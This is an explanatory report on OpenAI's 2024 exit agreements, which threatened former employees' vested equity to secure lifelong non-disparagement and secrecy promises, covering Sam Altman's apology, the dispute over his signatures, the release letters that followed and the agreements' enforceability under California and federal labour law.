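# Sam Altman's 2024 apology over OpenAI's exit agreements and the release of former employees from non-disparagement terms

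## What departing OpenAI employees were asked to sign

Until May 2024 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, told departing employees to sign an exit agreement that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. It warned them that refusing could cost them equity they had already earned as part of their pay. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), a report for the news site Vox, made the practice public on May 17. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day, and on May 23 the company began sending former staff release letters, which confirmed their equity and freed most of them from the promise.

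### Pay in units

OpenAI paid its employees in salary and equity. Business Insider reported a flat base salary of $300,000 and a yearly grant of around $500,000 in profit participation units (PPUs, or units), which made equity the larger part of the package. A unit was a claim on OpenAI's future profits, not ordinary stock. Employees held their units through holding companies named Aestas, and the holding-company documents gave OpenAI its powers over the units. One of these documents, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), opens with a warning that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to.

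The same agreement set when units vested, meaning that the employee had earned them. A quarter of a grant vested on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly steps over the next three years. Employees who resigned lost their unvested units, which is ordinary practice. But Vox explained that technology workers tend to assume a company cannot take back vested equity, just as it cannot take back salary it has already paid. They have some reason to think of it as wages, since, as Business Insider noted, people who join start-ups often accept lower starting pay to get equity.

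OpenAI was a private company, so holders of vested units could not sell them on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, a round that the company arranges so that investors can buy equity from current and former staff. Waits can still be long. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, interviewed Andrew Ho, a researcher who had left OpenAI that week with about $700,000 in equity. He could not sell any of it until the company had listed on the stock market and a further lockup period had passed.

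### From resignation to signature

New OpenAI employees accepted a unit grant agreement with a short clause requiring them to deliver "a general release of claims" within 60 days of leaving. If they did not, their units, including vested ones, would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". Mowshowitz reproduced the clause in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024). In a general release, a departing employee usually gives up legal claims against the employer. In posts that Mowshowitz quoted, Piper pointed out that even a careful reader of the clause could have expected nothing more than that. Nobody she spoke to at OpenAI had given the line much thought.

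The holding-company documents left the wording of the release to OpenAI. Under OpenAI's 2023 agreement, the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". It could not take away a departing employee's right to have the company cover certain legal costs, their right to some overdue payouts, or their claims about events after the departure. These protections did not prevent OpenAI from adding a non-disparagement clause.

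When an employee resigned, OpenAI (2024) sent a letter confirming their last day of work, when vesting stopped. The letter repeated that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. But a paragraph near the end of the release made it "null and void" unless the employee signed within seven days, and Vox reviewed two cases in which the papers expired after a week. An employee who missed that deadline formally still had more than seven weeks to deliver a release, but it had to be one that OpenAI accepted, and the draft OpenAI had offered had expired.

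Departing employees had only a week to find a lawyer and have them review a dense contract with perhaps millions of dollars at stake. According to emails that Vox obtained, one employee who asked for another week was told that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", adding that the company was "just doing things by the book". Most people signed. One who refused the first version and hired a lawyer then received papers with a different threat, that he would be unable to sell his units.

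A contract normally needs consideration, meaning something that each side gives the other, and without it a promise is usually not binding. A company that wants a departing employee's silence commonly pays severance for it. The only consideration OpenAI listed in the release was that the employee would keep their vested units. The employee therefore gave up legal claims and the freedom to criticise the company in return for keeping what, on any ordinary understanding, they already owned. That is one reason people later doubted whether the agreement was enforceable.

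### The clauses

The release had 25 numbered paragraphs, two of them blank. Much of it covered legal claims against OpenAI. Departing employees gave up all such claims, "known or unknown", including those over unpaid bonuses, discrimination and whistleblowing, except where the law does not allow a person to waive a claim. They could still file charges with government agencies and give them information, but they gave up any money that might result.

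In the non-disparagement clause, the employee agreed not to make "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI or its officers, directors, employees or equity holders. OpenAI set no end date, which is why Piper described the ban as lasting for the rest of a person's life. Some companies make the same promise in return, but OpenAI's standard form contained no such promise.

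The non-disparagement clause had no exception for true statements or public information. A former employee who told a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor could be in breach, Piper wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. That example may stretch the text a little. The clause covered statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", which might describe a critical newspaper article but hardly describes a private remark to a friend. There were also legal exceptions for obeying court orders and for the right of workers under US labour law to act together over their conditions.

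In the confidentiality clause, the employee promised to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". OpenAI allowed disclosure only to a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or domestic partner, parents and children. The employee was liable if any of these people revealed the terms. This duty was in addition to the usual one to protect trade secrets, which employees had accepted when they joined.

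An employee who broke any of these promises faced uncapped "liability for all damages OpenAI might incur". The company could also seek a court order, recover the equity and claim its legal fees. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, warned that a single critical blog entry might in principle lead to a claim for far more than everything its writer owned.

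It is less clear how much the agreement prohibited beyond criticism. The non-interference clause required the employee "not to interfere with OpenAI's relationship with" current or prospective employees, founders, portfolio companies, suppliers, vendors or investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* read this as a ban on nearly anything that might make the company less valuable, which would alarm former employees who now write AI policy or test AI models for safety. Jacob Hilton, who had signed an exit agreement, objected that the clause was only meant to stop people from poaching OpenAI's business relationships, and he asked where the text supported the broader reading. The reply was that "interference" in contracts usually covers whatever disrupts or impairs a business, and that the clause was broad enough to include the company's valuation. A note added to the post on June 1, 2024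 set out Hilton's view and acknowledged that its writers were not lawyers and were not confident he was wrong.

Hilton's reading fits the wording better. The employee promised to leave certain relationships alone, not to protect the company's value. But those relationships include the ones with investors and prospective employees, and sharp public criticism can put off either group, so a nervous former employee could not have settled the question by rereading the clause.

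Some former employees were more nervous than others. Beth Barnes, who went on to lead research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in the discussion under the post that she had signed and had assumed the clause could not possibly cover reasonable, factual criticism. It had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity. She thought signing had probably still affected her somewhat, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements. Hilton suspected that some people had felt quite constrained while others had never noticed the clause.

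Not everyone who signed had equity to lose. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI had asked departing employees for such promises since at least 2017, when it was purely a nonprofit and had no equity to give. One employee from that year confirmed in the comments that his exit agreement contained non-disparagement and secrecy terms but no threat to equity. In a staff message leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, dated the equity provision to 2019. Only those who left later had a large part of their savings at stake when they made these promises.

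### Which parts were unusual

Vox consulted four experts in employment and labour law and quoted one by name, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". People in the industry also objected. Soumith Chintala, a well-known machine-learning engineer, wrote that holding already earned stock hostage to a non-disparagement clause was not normal, and was worse at a company that paid mostly in equity.

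Many of the other terms had defenders, or were at least familiar to some people. Piper herself wrote that nondisclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, and Mowshowitz collected several similar reactions. The AI researcher Neel Nanda believed it was fairly standard for a non-disparagement agreement to forbid any mention of itself, though he thought it should not be, and he was outraged by the affair as a whole. Kevin Lacker said that companies commonly offer severance in exchange for such an agreement. He found it "sneaky" that the contract employees signed on joining mentioned only a general release, while the release they were later asked to sign included other terms. Another commenter argued that start-ups often use vested equity as leverage less openly, for instance by giving departing employees only 90 days to exercise their stock options.

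These were social media posts, not a survey of contracts, so they are weak evidence of what is standard. People also disagreed about the secrecy. Adam Gleave, another AI researcher, could think of no other technology company whose employees learned of a non-disparagement agreement only when leaving. Still, hardly anyone defended using vested equity to obtain a signature. When Piper checked how unusual the practice was, she found one other major company that did something similar, TikTok, and an older dispute involving Skype. She reported that the other leading AI labs had no such policy.

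### Daniel Kokotajlo and the end of the secret

The practice stayed out of the news for years because the confidentiality clause covered the agreement itself. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Those who signed could not warn a colleague who was thinking of resigning or tell a reporter why they would not comment. Outsiders could easily take their silence to mean that they had no serious complaints, and many current employees did not know the agreements existed.

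Daniel Kokotajlo did not sign the exit agreement. He had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned by April 18, 2024, "due to losing confidence" that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote that it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth and confirmed that they had kept only the rest. He was posting in a LessWrong thread started by simeon_c, a user who wanted donors to compensate him. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he was not yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". However, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, which limited what he could say.

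The same thread shows how little outsiders knew. One commenter reasoned that Kokotajlo must be talking about unvested equity, since nobody loses vested equity for declining to sign something when leaving. Another guessed that cashing out vested equity depended on signing, but was "really not confident". The first commenter later added a correction, saying that OpenAI's terms were "unusually brutal" and that keeping the equity did depend on signing.

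In the week of May 13, 2024, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned, as did Jan Leike, who co-led its work on controlling very capable AI systems with him. Leike's first public message was just "I resigned", and people began to ask why former employees said so little. On May 17, Piper, who had seen the exit agreement, reported that it banned former employees from criticizing OpenAI for life, barred them from acknowledging the ban, and threatened their vested equity. She named Kokotajlo as someone who had refused to sign.

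After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson sent Piper a statement that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

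## Altman's post of May 18, 2024 and the dispute over what he knew

Altman replied on X on May 18, the day after the Vox story. He denied that OpenAI had ever taken back vested equity, promised that it would not, and apologised for a threat he said he had not known about. Four days later Vox published company documents that he had signed, and people have argued ever since about whether he was telling the truth.

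### What Altman promised

The post began, "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity". After reviewing hundreds of pages of leaked documents, Piper still treated this as technically true. But it is a weaker assurance than it looks, because OpenAI had no reason to cancel the units of people who signed the release, and most did. Anyone who left without signing had 60 days to deliver a release, so when Altman wrote, the deadline had not yet passed for those who had left in April 2024. Kokotajlo, who had resigned by April 18, may have been one of them.

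Altman then promised that OpenAI would not take back equity "if people do not sign a separation agreement" or, he added in brackets, a non-disparagement agreement. This covered people who refused to sign, but most former employees had signed and might now want to speak. Piper's first story had said that a departing employee could lose all their vested equity by declining to sign the document "or if they violate it". Altman gave no specific assurance about violations. His next words were "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". If he meant that as a rule, it would protect someone who had broken the agreement, but he may have meant it only as emphasis. He also did not mention selling equity, although OpenAI had told at least one person that he would be excluded from tender offers if he refused to sign.

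Some readers also suspected that Altman had written "equity" so that his promise would not cover PPUs, the profit participation units OpenAI paid its staff in. They were probably too suspicious. As far as they knew, employees held no other kind of equity in the company, so a promise that excluded PPUs would not have covered anything.

Altman apologised for "a provision about potential equity cancellation in our previous exit docs". He wrote that it should never have been in "any documents or communication". Employees had also accepted a version of it in their unit grant agreements when they joined, and OpenAI had put it in the holding-company documents. He called the exit documents "previous", but Piper published papers of the same kind dated April 29, 2024, less than three weeks before the post. He apologised only for the threat to equity, and expressed no regret about asking people for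 a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or about the secrecy.

Altman then wrote the sentence that caused the dispute: "i did not know this was happening and i should have". It is unclear what "this" refers to. Piper took Altman to mean that he had not known OpenAI had provisions threatening equity. He could also have meant that he had not known staff were using such a provision to get signatures. The word "happening" fits this second reading somewhat better, because it suits a practice more than a clause. The distinction matters because the documents Altman signed contained the clause, but they are much weaker evidence about what he knew of the emails and deadlines that departing employees received.

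Altman also wrote that "the team was already in the process of fixing the standard exit paperwork" and had been for "the past month or so". If so, somebody at OpenAI had understood the problem by about mid-April, before Vox reported it. Altman did not explain what the team was changing or when he had heard about it.

Last, Altman said that people who had signed one of the old agreements and were worried about it "can contact me and we'll fix that too". He did not release anyone from an agreement or explain what the fix would be. Former employees who wanted a fix had to tell the chief executive that they were worried about a promise not to criticise the company. Those most afraid of retaliation were the least likely to do that, and anyone who missed the post would not have known to ask. Zvi Mowshowitz said soon afterwards that OpenAI had so far put no fix in place beyond this invitation to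 seek relief in private.

### What the executives had signed

Other executives repeated the apology inside the company. In the leaked message in which he dated the equity provision to 2019, Jason Kwon told employees that "The team did catch this ~month ago" and that the delay "is on me". His timing agrees with Altman's. But OpenAI has also said that it discovered the problem in February 2024 and began changing the paperwork in April. By that account, the company kept using the old terms for at least two months after noticing the problem.

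"Catch" suggests an error that everyone had missed. The documents that Vox published on May 22 made this harder to believe, because senior people had signed them. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the recently departed vice-president for personnel, had signed a separation letter containing the threat to vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release itself and the papers of April 29.

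Altman's signature appeared three times on the signature page of the holding-company documents, dated April 10, 2023, which contained the same threat and gave OpenAI other broad powers over equity. Piper had turned to that page to find out who at the company had set up these terms.

These signatures are not equally strong evidence of what each executive knew. The letter that Kwon and Yoon signed was meant to tell departing staff what they had to do, and it stated the condition on their equity in one plain sentence. It is hard to see how either of them could have read the letter and missed it, but they might not have read it, since companies often add an executive's signature to form letters automatically. Kwon, however, had been OpenAI's general counsel as recently as 2023, so he was responsible for its contracts in a way that Lightcap and Yoon were not. Altman signed a set of corporate papers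 in which the release requirement was one provision among many. Although the headlines were mostly about Altman, the evidence against him is weaker than the evidence against Kwon.

OpenAI did little to clear this up. When Vox asked whether and how the clauses had got into the holding-company documents without Altman's knowledge, the company did not answer directly. Kwon sent a statement apologising for the distress to staff and saying that the company was working on a fix. Vox also asked whether Altman's signature contradicted his public account, but got no response. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, the documents "suggest Altman did know". A spokesperson repeated to Gizmodo that OpenAI would never take away vested equity and apologised for changing the language so late, but did not explain the signatures.

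On May 22, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took employees' questions about the non-disparagement agreements in person at the company's regular weekly meeting, according to an unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Bloomberg did not report their answers. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, addressed the actress Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers.

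The journalist Karen Hao covers the same weeks in her book *Empire of AI*. According to a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, OpenAI tried to explain the equity terms, the Johansson affair and its safety record at a single all-hands meeting, apparently the one on May 22. More reporting then suggested that executives had known more than they first admitted. At a later meeting, Altman conceded that the problem was broader and older than the leadership had claimed. As the summary describes it, his concession did not include saying that he had known about it.

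OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 because he "was not consistently candid in his communications", and he had returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Many employees had thought the directors were being unreasonable. According to the same summary of Hao's book, the exit agreements had by then led some employees to consider that the board might have had a point.

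### Could he have signed without knowing?

Altman's signature shows that he approved the holding-company documents and had the opportunity to read them. That is enough for most legal purposes, because a contract generally binds its signers whether or not they have read it. But the signature does not show that he read the clause, understood what it would mean for a researcher who resigned, or remembered it thirteen months later.

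There are decent reasons to think he did know. Equity was the larger part of what OpenAI paid people, and a power to cancel it after vesting was unusual enough that a lawyer would probably have pointed it out. Hundreds of people may also have promised never to criticise OpenAI when they left, though the standard papers gave them nothing new in return, and critics argued that a chief executive would surely have wondered why they all agreed. This is a good argument only if Altman knew about the non-disparagement promises, and his post leaves unclear whether he did.

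Altman may have missed the provision through carelessness. If it dated from 2019, as Kwon said, the lawyers who prepared the 2023 documents may have carried it over from older ones, and nobody may have thought it worth mentioning. Chief executives also sign many papers on the advice of counsel. If Altman had read the release clause in the holding-company documents with care, he would have learned that people who did not sign a release would lose their vested units, which is what he apologised for not knowing. He might still not have learned that the release would forbid criticism, because the clause left its wording to OpenAI.

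Altman may instead have known about the clause but not the practice. He would then have approved a power to cancel units, perhaps thinking of it as protection against lawsuits, without knowing that staff were giving people seven days to sign away their right to criticise the company. In that case, his post would be roughly true about what was "happening" but misleading about the provision.

Some people defended Altman, not very persuasively, on the grounds that he is too shrewd to have approved terms that would cause a scandal as soon as they came out. OpenAI had bound former employees to keep the terms secret, and the secret had held for years, so a shrewd person might reasonably have expected it to keep holding.

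Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding its rival Anthropic, recorded a similar incident from June 2019 in his private notes. Amodei found a new provision as OpenAI was closing an investment from Microsoft. It would let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI, which undercut a commitment he had asked Altman to protect. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman has said he does not remember this. The incident is consistent with both the view that Altman lies about contracts and the view that he does not know what is in them.

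Some kinds of evidence could settle what Altman knew. Lawyers usually send a summary with documents for signature, and a covering note from 2019 or 2023 that mentioned the release requirement would count heavily against him. So would a record showing that someone had asked him about a disputed case. Vox could not establish, for instance, who had authorised the second threat, about selling units, to the employee who hired a lawyer. A few people had agreements in which the company also promised not to disparage them. Somebody must have negotiated those for OpenAI, and if Altman did, he had seen the terms. It would also help to know who told him about the problem that the team had caught, and on what day. Drafts that passed only between lawyers, with a bare request for his signature at the end, would make his account much easier to accept.

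None of this has appeared in the reporting. The public evidence fits Altman signing without noticing the condition about as well as it fits him knowing about it. Inattention is a less convincing explanation for the whole leadership, because Kwon, Yoon and Lightcap would all have had to miss the same condition in papers the company repeatedly gave departing employees.

### Markov's declaration and the Musk trial

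The accusation that Altman had lied reached a court in April 2025. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing Altman and the company for abandoning their nonprofit mission. Twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, asked the judge to accept an amicus brief, in which outsiders to a case offer the court information or arguments. One of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, attached a three-page declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how involved he was in them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, Fortune).

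Markov based this on a sequence of events. According to the news site Futurism, Altman told an all-hands meeting that he had not known about the clause, and Vox then published the documents with his signature. The meeting may well have been the one on May 22, the day Vox published them. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes Markov introducing his conclusion with the words "This course of events led me to believe". He could testify to what Altman told the staff, so his account adds that Altman made the denial directly to employees as well as on X. But he inferred what Altman knew from the same signatures as everyone else. He then went much further, concluding that Altman was probably also lying about other things, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter.

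Markov was working at Anthropic by this time, so he had an obvious reason to want OpenAI to look bad. But he also had a reason to stay out of the case, as he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk". OpenAI did not respond directly to his statements about Altman and commented only on its plans for the nonprofit.

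The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief. In a footnote to her order on the motions to dismiss, she wrote that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues." At that stage she was deciding whether Musk's claims could proceed as a matter of law, so testimony about staff meetings did not help, and she made no finding on whether Markov was right.

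The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and Altman's honesty was one of its main subjects. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo opened his cross-examination on May 12 by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman replied, "I believe so." When Molo said that business associates had called him a liar, Altman answered that he had heard people say that. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) records no question about the exit papers. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's side relied on testimony from Murati, the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the former director Helen Toner, and on older complaints from Altman's career.

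Molo also brought up a New Yorker profile of Altman, but the judge quickly stopped him, Tech Brew reported. He suggested, too, that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by saying he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman acknowledged an indirect stake through an investment by Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. His lawyers later complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). To decide the case on that argument, the jurors did not need to form a view on what Altman had known about the exit agreements.

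## The letters releasing former employees

In his May 18 post, Altman had invited worried former employees to contact him individually. On May 22, the day Vox published the signed documents, OpenAI told Vox that it was "identifying and reaching out to former employees who signed a standard exit agreement". It would tell them that their vested equity was safe and that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement clause.

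In a fuller statement that evening, OpenAI extended the promise about equity to people who had never signed. It also said it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers for future leavers. It said it would release former employees from the clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

### Three wordings

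The release letters began to arrive on May 23. In one, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed the exit agreement. It also acknowledged that departing employees "may have been informed" that they had to sign to keep their units. This wording was evasive, because OpenAI's own separation letters contained that requirement.

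The promise not to cancel units mattered most to people who had refused to sign, since they stood to lose all their units after 60 days. It protected people who had signed less fully, because the exit agreement separately allowed OpenAI to "recover" equity from anyone who broke it, and the promise did not clearly cover that. Those who had signed also needed to know whether they still had to keep quiet.

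Former employees compared their letters in the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* and found that the wording differed. A man who had left in 2017 quoted his as saying that OpenAI "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". Another version, apparently for people who left after 2019, said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement".

Once OpenAI releases someone from the non-disparagement clause, that person's duty ends, and a later chief executive has nothing to enforce. If the company only states what it intends to do about the clause, the duty remains. Mowshowitz objected that companies can change their minds, or claim to, when circumstances change.

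The weaker wording covered more, however, because "the Agreement" included every clause, including the one on confidentiality, while the employee who left in 2017 was released from two promises and still had to keep the others. OpenAI told Beth Barnes that it would release her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions of her general release, but said only that it did not intend to enforce such provisions in other documents she had signed.

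It is unclear what "non-solicitation" refers to. The word appears once in the 2024 exit agreement, in a list of promises that employees would be liable for breaking, and none of the numbered paragraphs sets out a duty by that name. The closest is the clause against interfering with OpenAI's relationships. If Hilton was right that this clause only forbade poaching, the letters probably ended it too. If it forbade more than that, part of it may have survived.

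### Who received one

In the same comments, Piper gave the best account of who received letters. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not received one, apart from people with mutual clauses. Those who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive a letter, but in every case she knew of, OpenAI released them when they emailed its human resources department. So the earliest leavers still had to hear about the releases and ask for one, much as under Altman's original offer.

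People with mutual non-disparagement clauses were not released. Piper said they included Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leadership. Hilton guessed that the exception covered only the group that left to start Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. OpenAI could have released them while keeping its own promise, but then they could have criticised the company and it could not have criticised them back. It would have been fairer to let each of them choose whether to end both promises. The exception covered few people, but they were among those who knew most about how OpenAI was run.

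The man who left in 2017 wanted to announce his release, but noticed that he was still under a duty not to acknowledge that the agreement had existed. He did not think he could even say "I used to be bound by a non-disparagement agreement". Before saying anything in public, he asked human resources for permission and got it. He wrote that he would have been more hesitant to speak without it.

One commenter wondered whether he had been "unusually cautious or pedantic", but he was probably reading his papers correctly. Under the 2024 exit agreement, waiving one provision does not waive any other unless OpenAI expressly says so. If the 2017 version had a similar line, a release from two clauses left the secrecy clause in force. Another commenter assumed that the letters saying OpenAI did not intend to enforce "the Agreement" covered secrecy too, so people who received those letters had less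 reason to worry.

### Five in 500

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared within about nine days of the letters. It estimated that 500 or more people might have signed non-disparagement terms, found five who had publicly reported being released, and concluded that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone.

Five in 500, or 1 percent, is roughly the share of former staff who had announced a release in the first days after the letters went out, not the share who had been released. To be counted, a person had to have signed, received a letter, felt free to mention it and wanted to do so publicly. Hilton, who had been released himself, said people might stay quiet because some legal ambiguity remained and OpenAI had other ways to retaliate. He added that some were still deciding what to say, most did not want to be associated with a controversy, and most had no wish to disparage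 their former employer anyway.

The figure of 500 is also uncertain because it came from a list of former staff, not a list of signed agreements. Three people in prominent AI policy and safety jobs were removed from the post's list of possible signatories after they said they had never signed.

The post also proposed getting better information by adapting the warrant canary, a public statement that a company has never received a secret government demand for data, which the company removes if it receives one. Former OpenAI employees who were free to speak would say so, making the silence of the rest stronger evidence that they were still bound. This works only if people who are free usually speak up. Suppose OpenAI had released all 500 and five had announced it. Then 99 percent of released people would have stayed silent, as would anyone still under the agreement, so one person's silence would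 have been almost no evidence of whether they had been released.

Piper had better evidence. She had been in touch with around half a dozen former employees before the letters went out, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Many others she contacted afterwards said the same. The first group is more useful because she had not chosen them by whether they had been released, and she heard back from every one.

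If the half dozen were exactly six signatories chosen at random, the chance that all six had been released would be *p*⁶, where *p* is the share of all signatories released. At a release rate of 50 percent, that chance would be 1.6 percent, and it would stay below 5 percent for any rate up to about 60 percent.

Six releases in six cases rule out that OpenAI released only a token few former employees, but they do not show that it released everyone. If it had released 70 percent, six out of six would still come up about 12 percent of the time, and 150 of 500 people would still be under the old terms. Ruling out any share below 95 percent at the 5 percent significance level would take 59 releases in a row.

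Piper's sources were self-selected, since they were willing to talk to a reporter about a secret agreement. If OpenAI had been withholding releases from likely critics, and had some idea who they were, her sources should have been among the first denied one, so their releases are stronger evidence that it was not doing this. But if OpenAI was withholding releases from a few people in influential jobs, six ordinary former employees' releases might not have revealed it. Piper did say that the six belonged to no identifiable group that OpenAI could have picked out for release.

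A commenter replied to her that the silence of people in AI policy and safety testing was still surprising, because an active promise not to criticise OpenAI would seem to disqualify them from such work. These people had more reason than most to announce a release, so their silence is slightly stronger evidence that they were still bound. Piper guessed that all of them had been released if they had ever signed. Barnes, of METR, had been on the list and said publicly that OpenAI had released her. Piper thought that anyone OpenAI had left out would probably have told her anonymously.

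Secretly leaving people out would also have been a strange risk for a company already in trouble over secret agreements. Nearly everyone with a standard agreement after 2019 probably got a letter. The known gaps were early leavers who did not write in and people with mutual clauses.

### Could OpenAI go back on the letters?

Mowshowitz doubted that the release was legally binding. As he understood it, OpenAI and the former employee would have to sign a new agreement. The employee had given nothing in return, and it was unclear whether the letter's sender had authority to give up the company's rights. Barnes noted that her exit agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, and she had only an informal email.

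OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement specified California law, which largely resolves the problem that former employees gave no consideration for their release. The state's Civil Code defines an obligation as a duty "to do or not to do a certain thing", as *There Two Ways To Create An Obligation* (2015) explains, so a promise not to criticise qualifies. Section 1541, in the text given by FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025), lets the party owed the duty end it by a release "in writing, with or without new consideration". OpenAI was that party, so a former employee did not have to give it anything in return for a written release to be valid.

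The wording still matters. *Release Agreement (CA)* (McGinity, 2018), a practice guide for lawyers, notes that a written release given for nothing in return must expressly show an intention to extinguish the obligation. A promise to do so later is not a release. "Is releasing you" meets that requirement easily, but "does not intend to enforce" probably doesn't, because it implies that there is still something to enforce. OpenAI's public statements were also inconsistent. It told Vox "we're releasing former employees", but the statement it gave CNBC, which Quartz reproduced, said "we'll release" them.

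Barnes's objection is weaker than it looks. The agreement says that it "may only be amended or modified by a writing signed by the Parties", but the next sentence deals separately with waivers and does not require two signatures for those. A company that gives up its own right is more naturally waiving a provision than amending the contract. OpenAI would also have to make the awkward argument that its own letter was worthless because the employee had not signed it. It could hardly claim that human resources lacked authority to send the letters, since the company announced the same release to reporters and to its current staff. A cautious recipient could still have asked for a letter signed by an executive and added their own signature.

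People who received only the statement of intent might invoke promissory estoppel, which can make a promise binding without consideration. As McGinity summarises it, a promise binds when its maker should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. A former employee who read the letter and then published a critical essay would have a good case. OpenAI could reply that stating an intention is not making a promise, though it sent these letters so that people would stop worrying about the agreement. Estoppel would give much less protection to someone who had stayed silent and so had not yet relied on the letter. If OpenAI withdrew its assurance, it might be able to hold that person to the non-disparagement clause from then on.

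A former employee would also need money to win such a dispute. The exit agreement sent disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco, with each side paying half the costs. The winner could recover its legal fees from the loser, so even someone with a sound defence would have to pay for it first and risk paying OpenAI's legal fees too.

### Was the original promise enforceable?

The defects in the letters matter less if the exit agreement never bound anyone. Barnes wrote that she understood from legal advice she had since received that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Mowshowitz cited a lawyer who thought it looked invalid because it lacked consideration and the ban on criticism came as a surprise.

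OpenAI could answer that the unit grant agreements had always made the units conditional on a release, so keeping them was worth something. That argument is reasonable for the part of the document in which employees gave up legal claims, but poor for lifelong silence, which the unit grant agreement never mentioned.

California law also bars employers from using a separation agreement to stop people disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, under section 12964.5 of the Government Code, set out in CaseMine's *Cal. Gov. Code § 12964.5*. If a non-disparagement clause limits what someone can reveal about working conditions, it must state, in substantially the statute's words, that the person may still discuss such acts. A provision that breaks these rules is unenforceable.

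OpenAI's 2024 agreement does not contain the sentence stating that employees may discuss unlawful conduct in general. It has several exceptions, including one for disclosures about sexual harassment. OpenAI could argue that together they have the same effect, but that argument seems weak. It is less clear how much of the clause would be unenforceable. Read literally, the statute makes the whole provision unenforceable, even against someone who only wants to call OpenAI's research careless. An arbitrator might prefer to protect disclosures about unlawful acts and leave the rest in place.

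The statute also requires employers to give people a reasonable time, at least five business days, to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven days would normally just meet that minimum, but not if they included a public holiday. A week might still be unreasonable for a contract this complicated.

Before it was amended, this law covered documents that employers required in exchange for a raise or bonus, or as a condition of employment, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The amendment that added separation agreements took effect on January 1, 2022, as recorded in CaseMine's *Ca. Gov. Code § 12964.5*, so people who left OpenAI before then would have to rely on other arguments.

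Federal labour law offers one ground for challenging OpenAI's exit agreement. In *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 case about a hospital, the National Labor Relations Board ruled against severance agreements with broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NLRB Rules Severance Agreements with Confidentiality Provisions Violate Employee NLRA Rights* notes that the hospital's ban on disparagement had no time limit; neither did OpenAI's. The Board held that offering such an agreement broke the law, whether or not the employee signed. But the decision protects only non-supervisory employees, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), and the rights concern working conditions, so criticism of OpenAI's approach to AI risk would often fall outside them. OpenAI could also cite its agreement's exception for labour-law rights.

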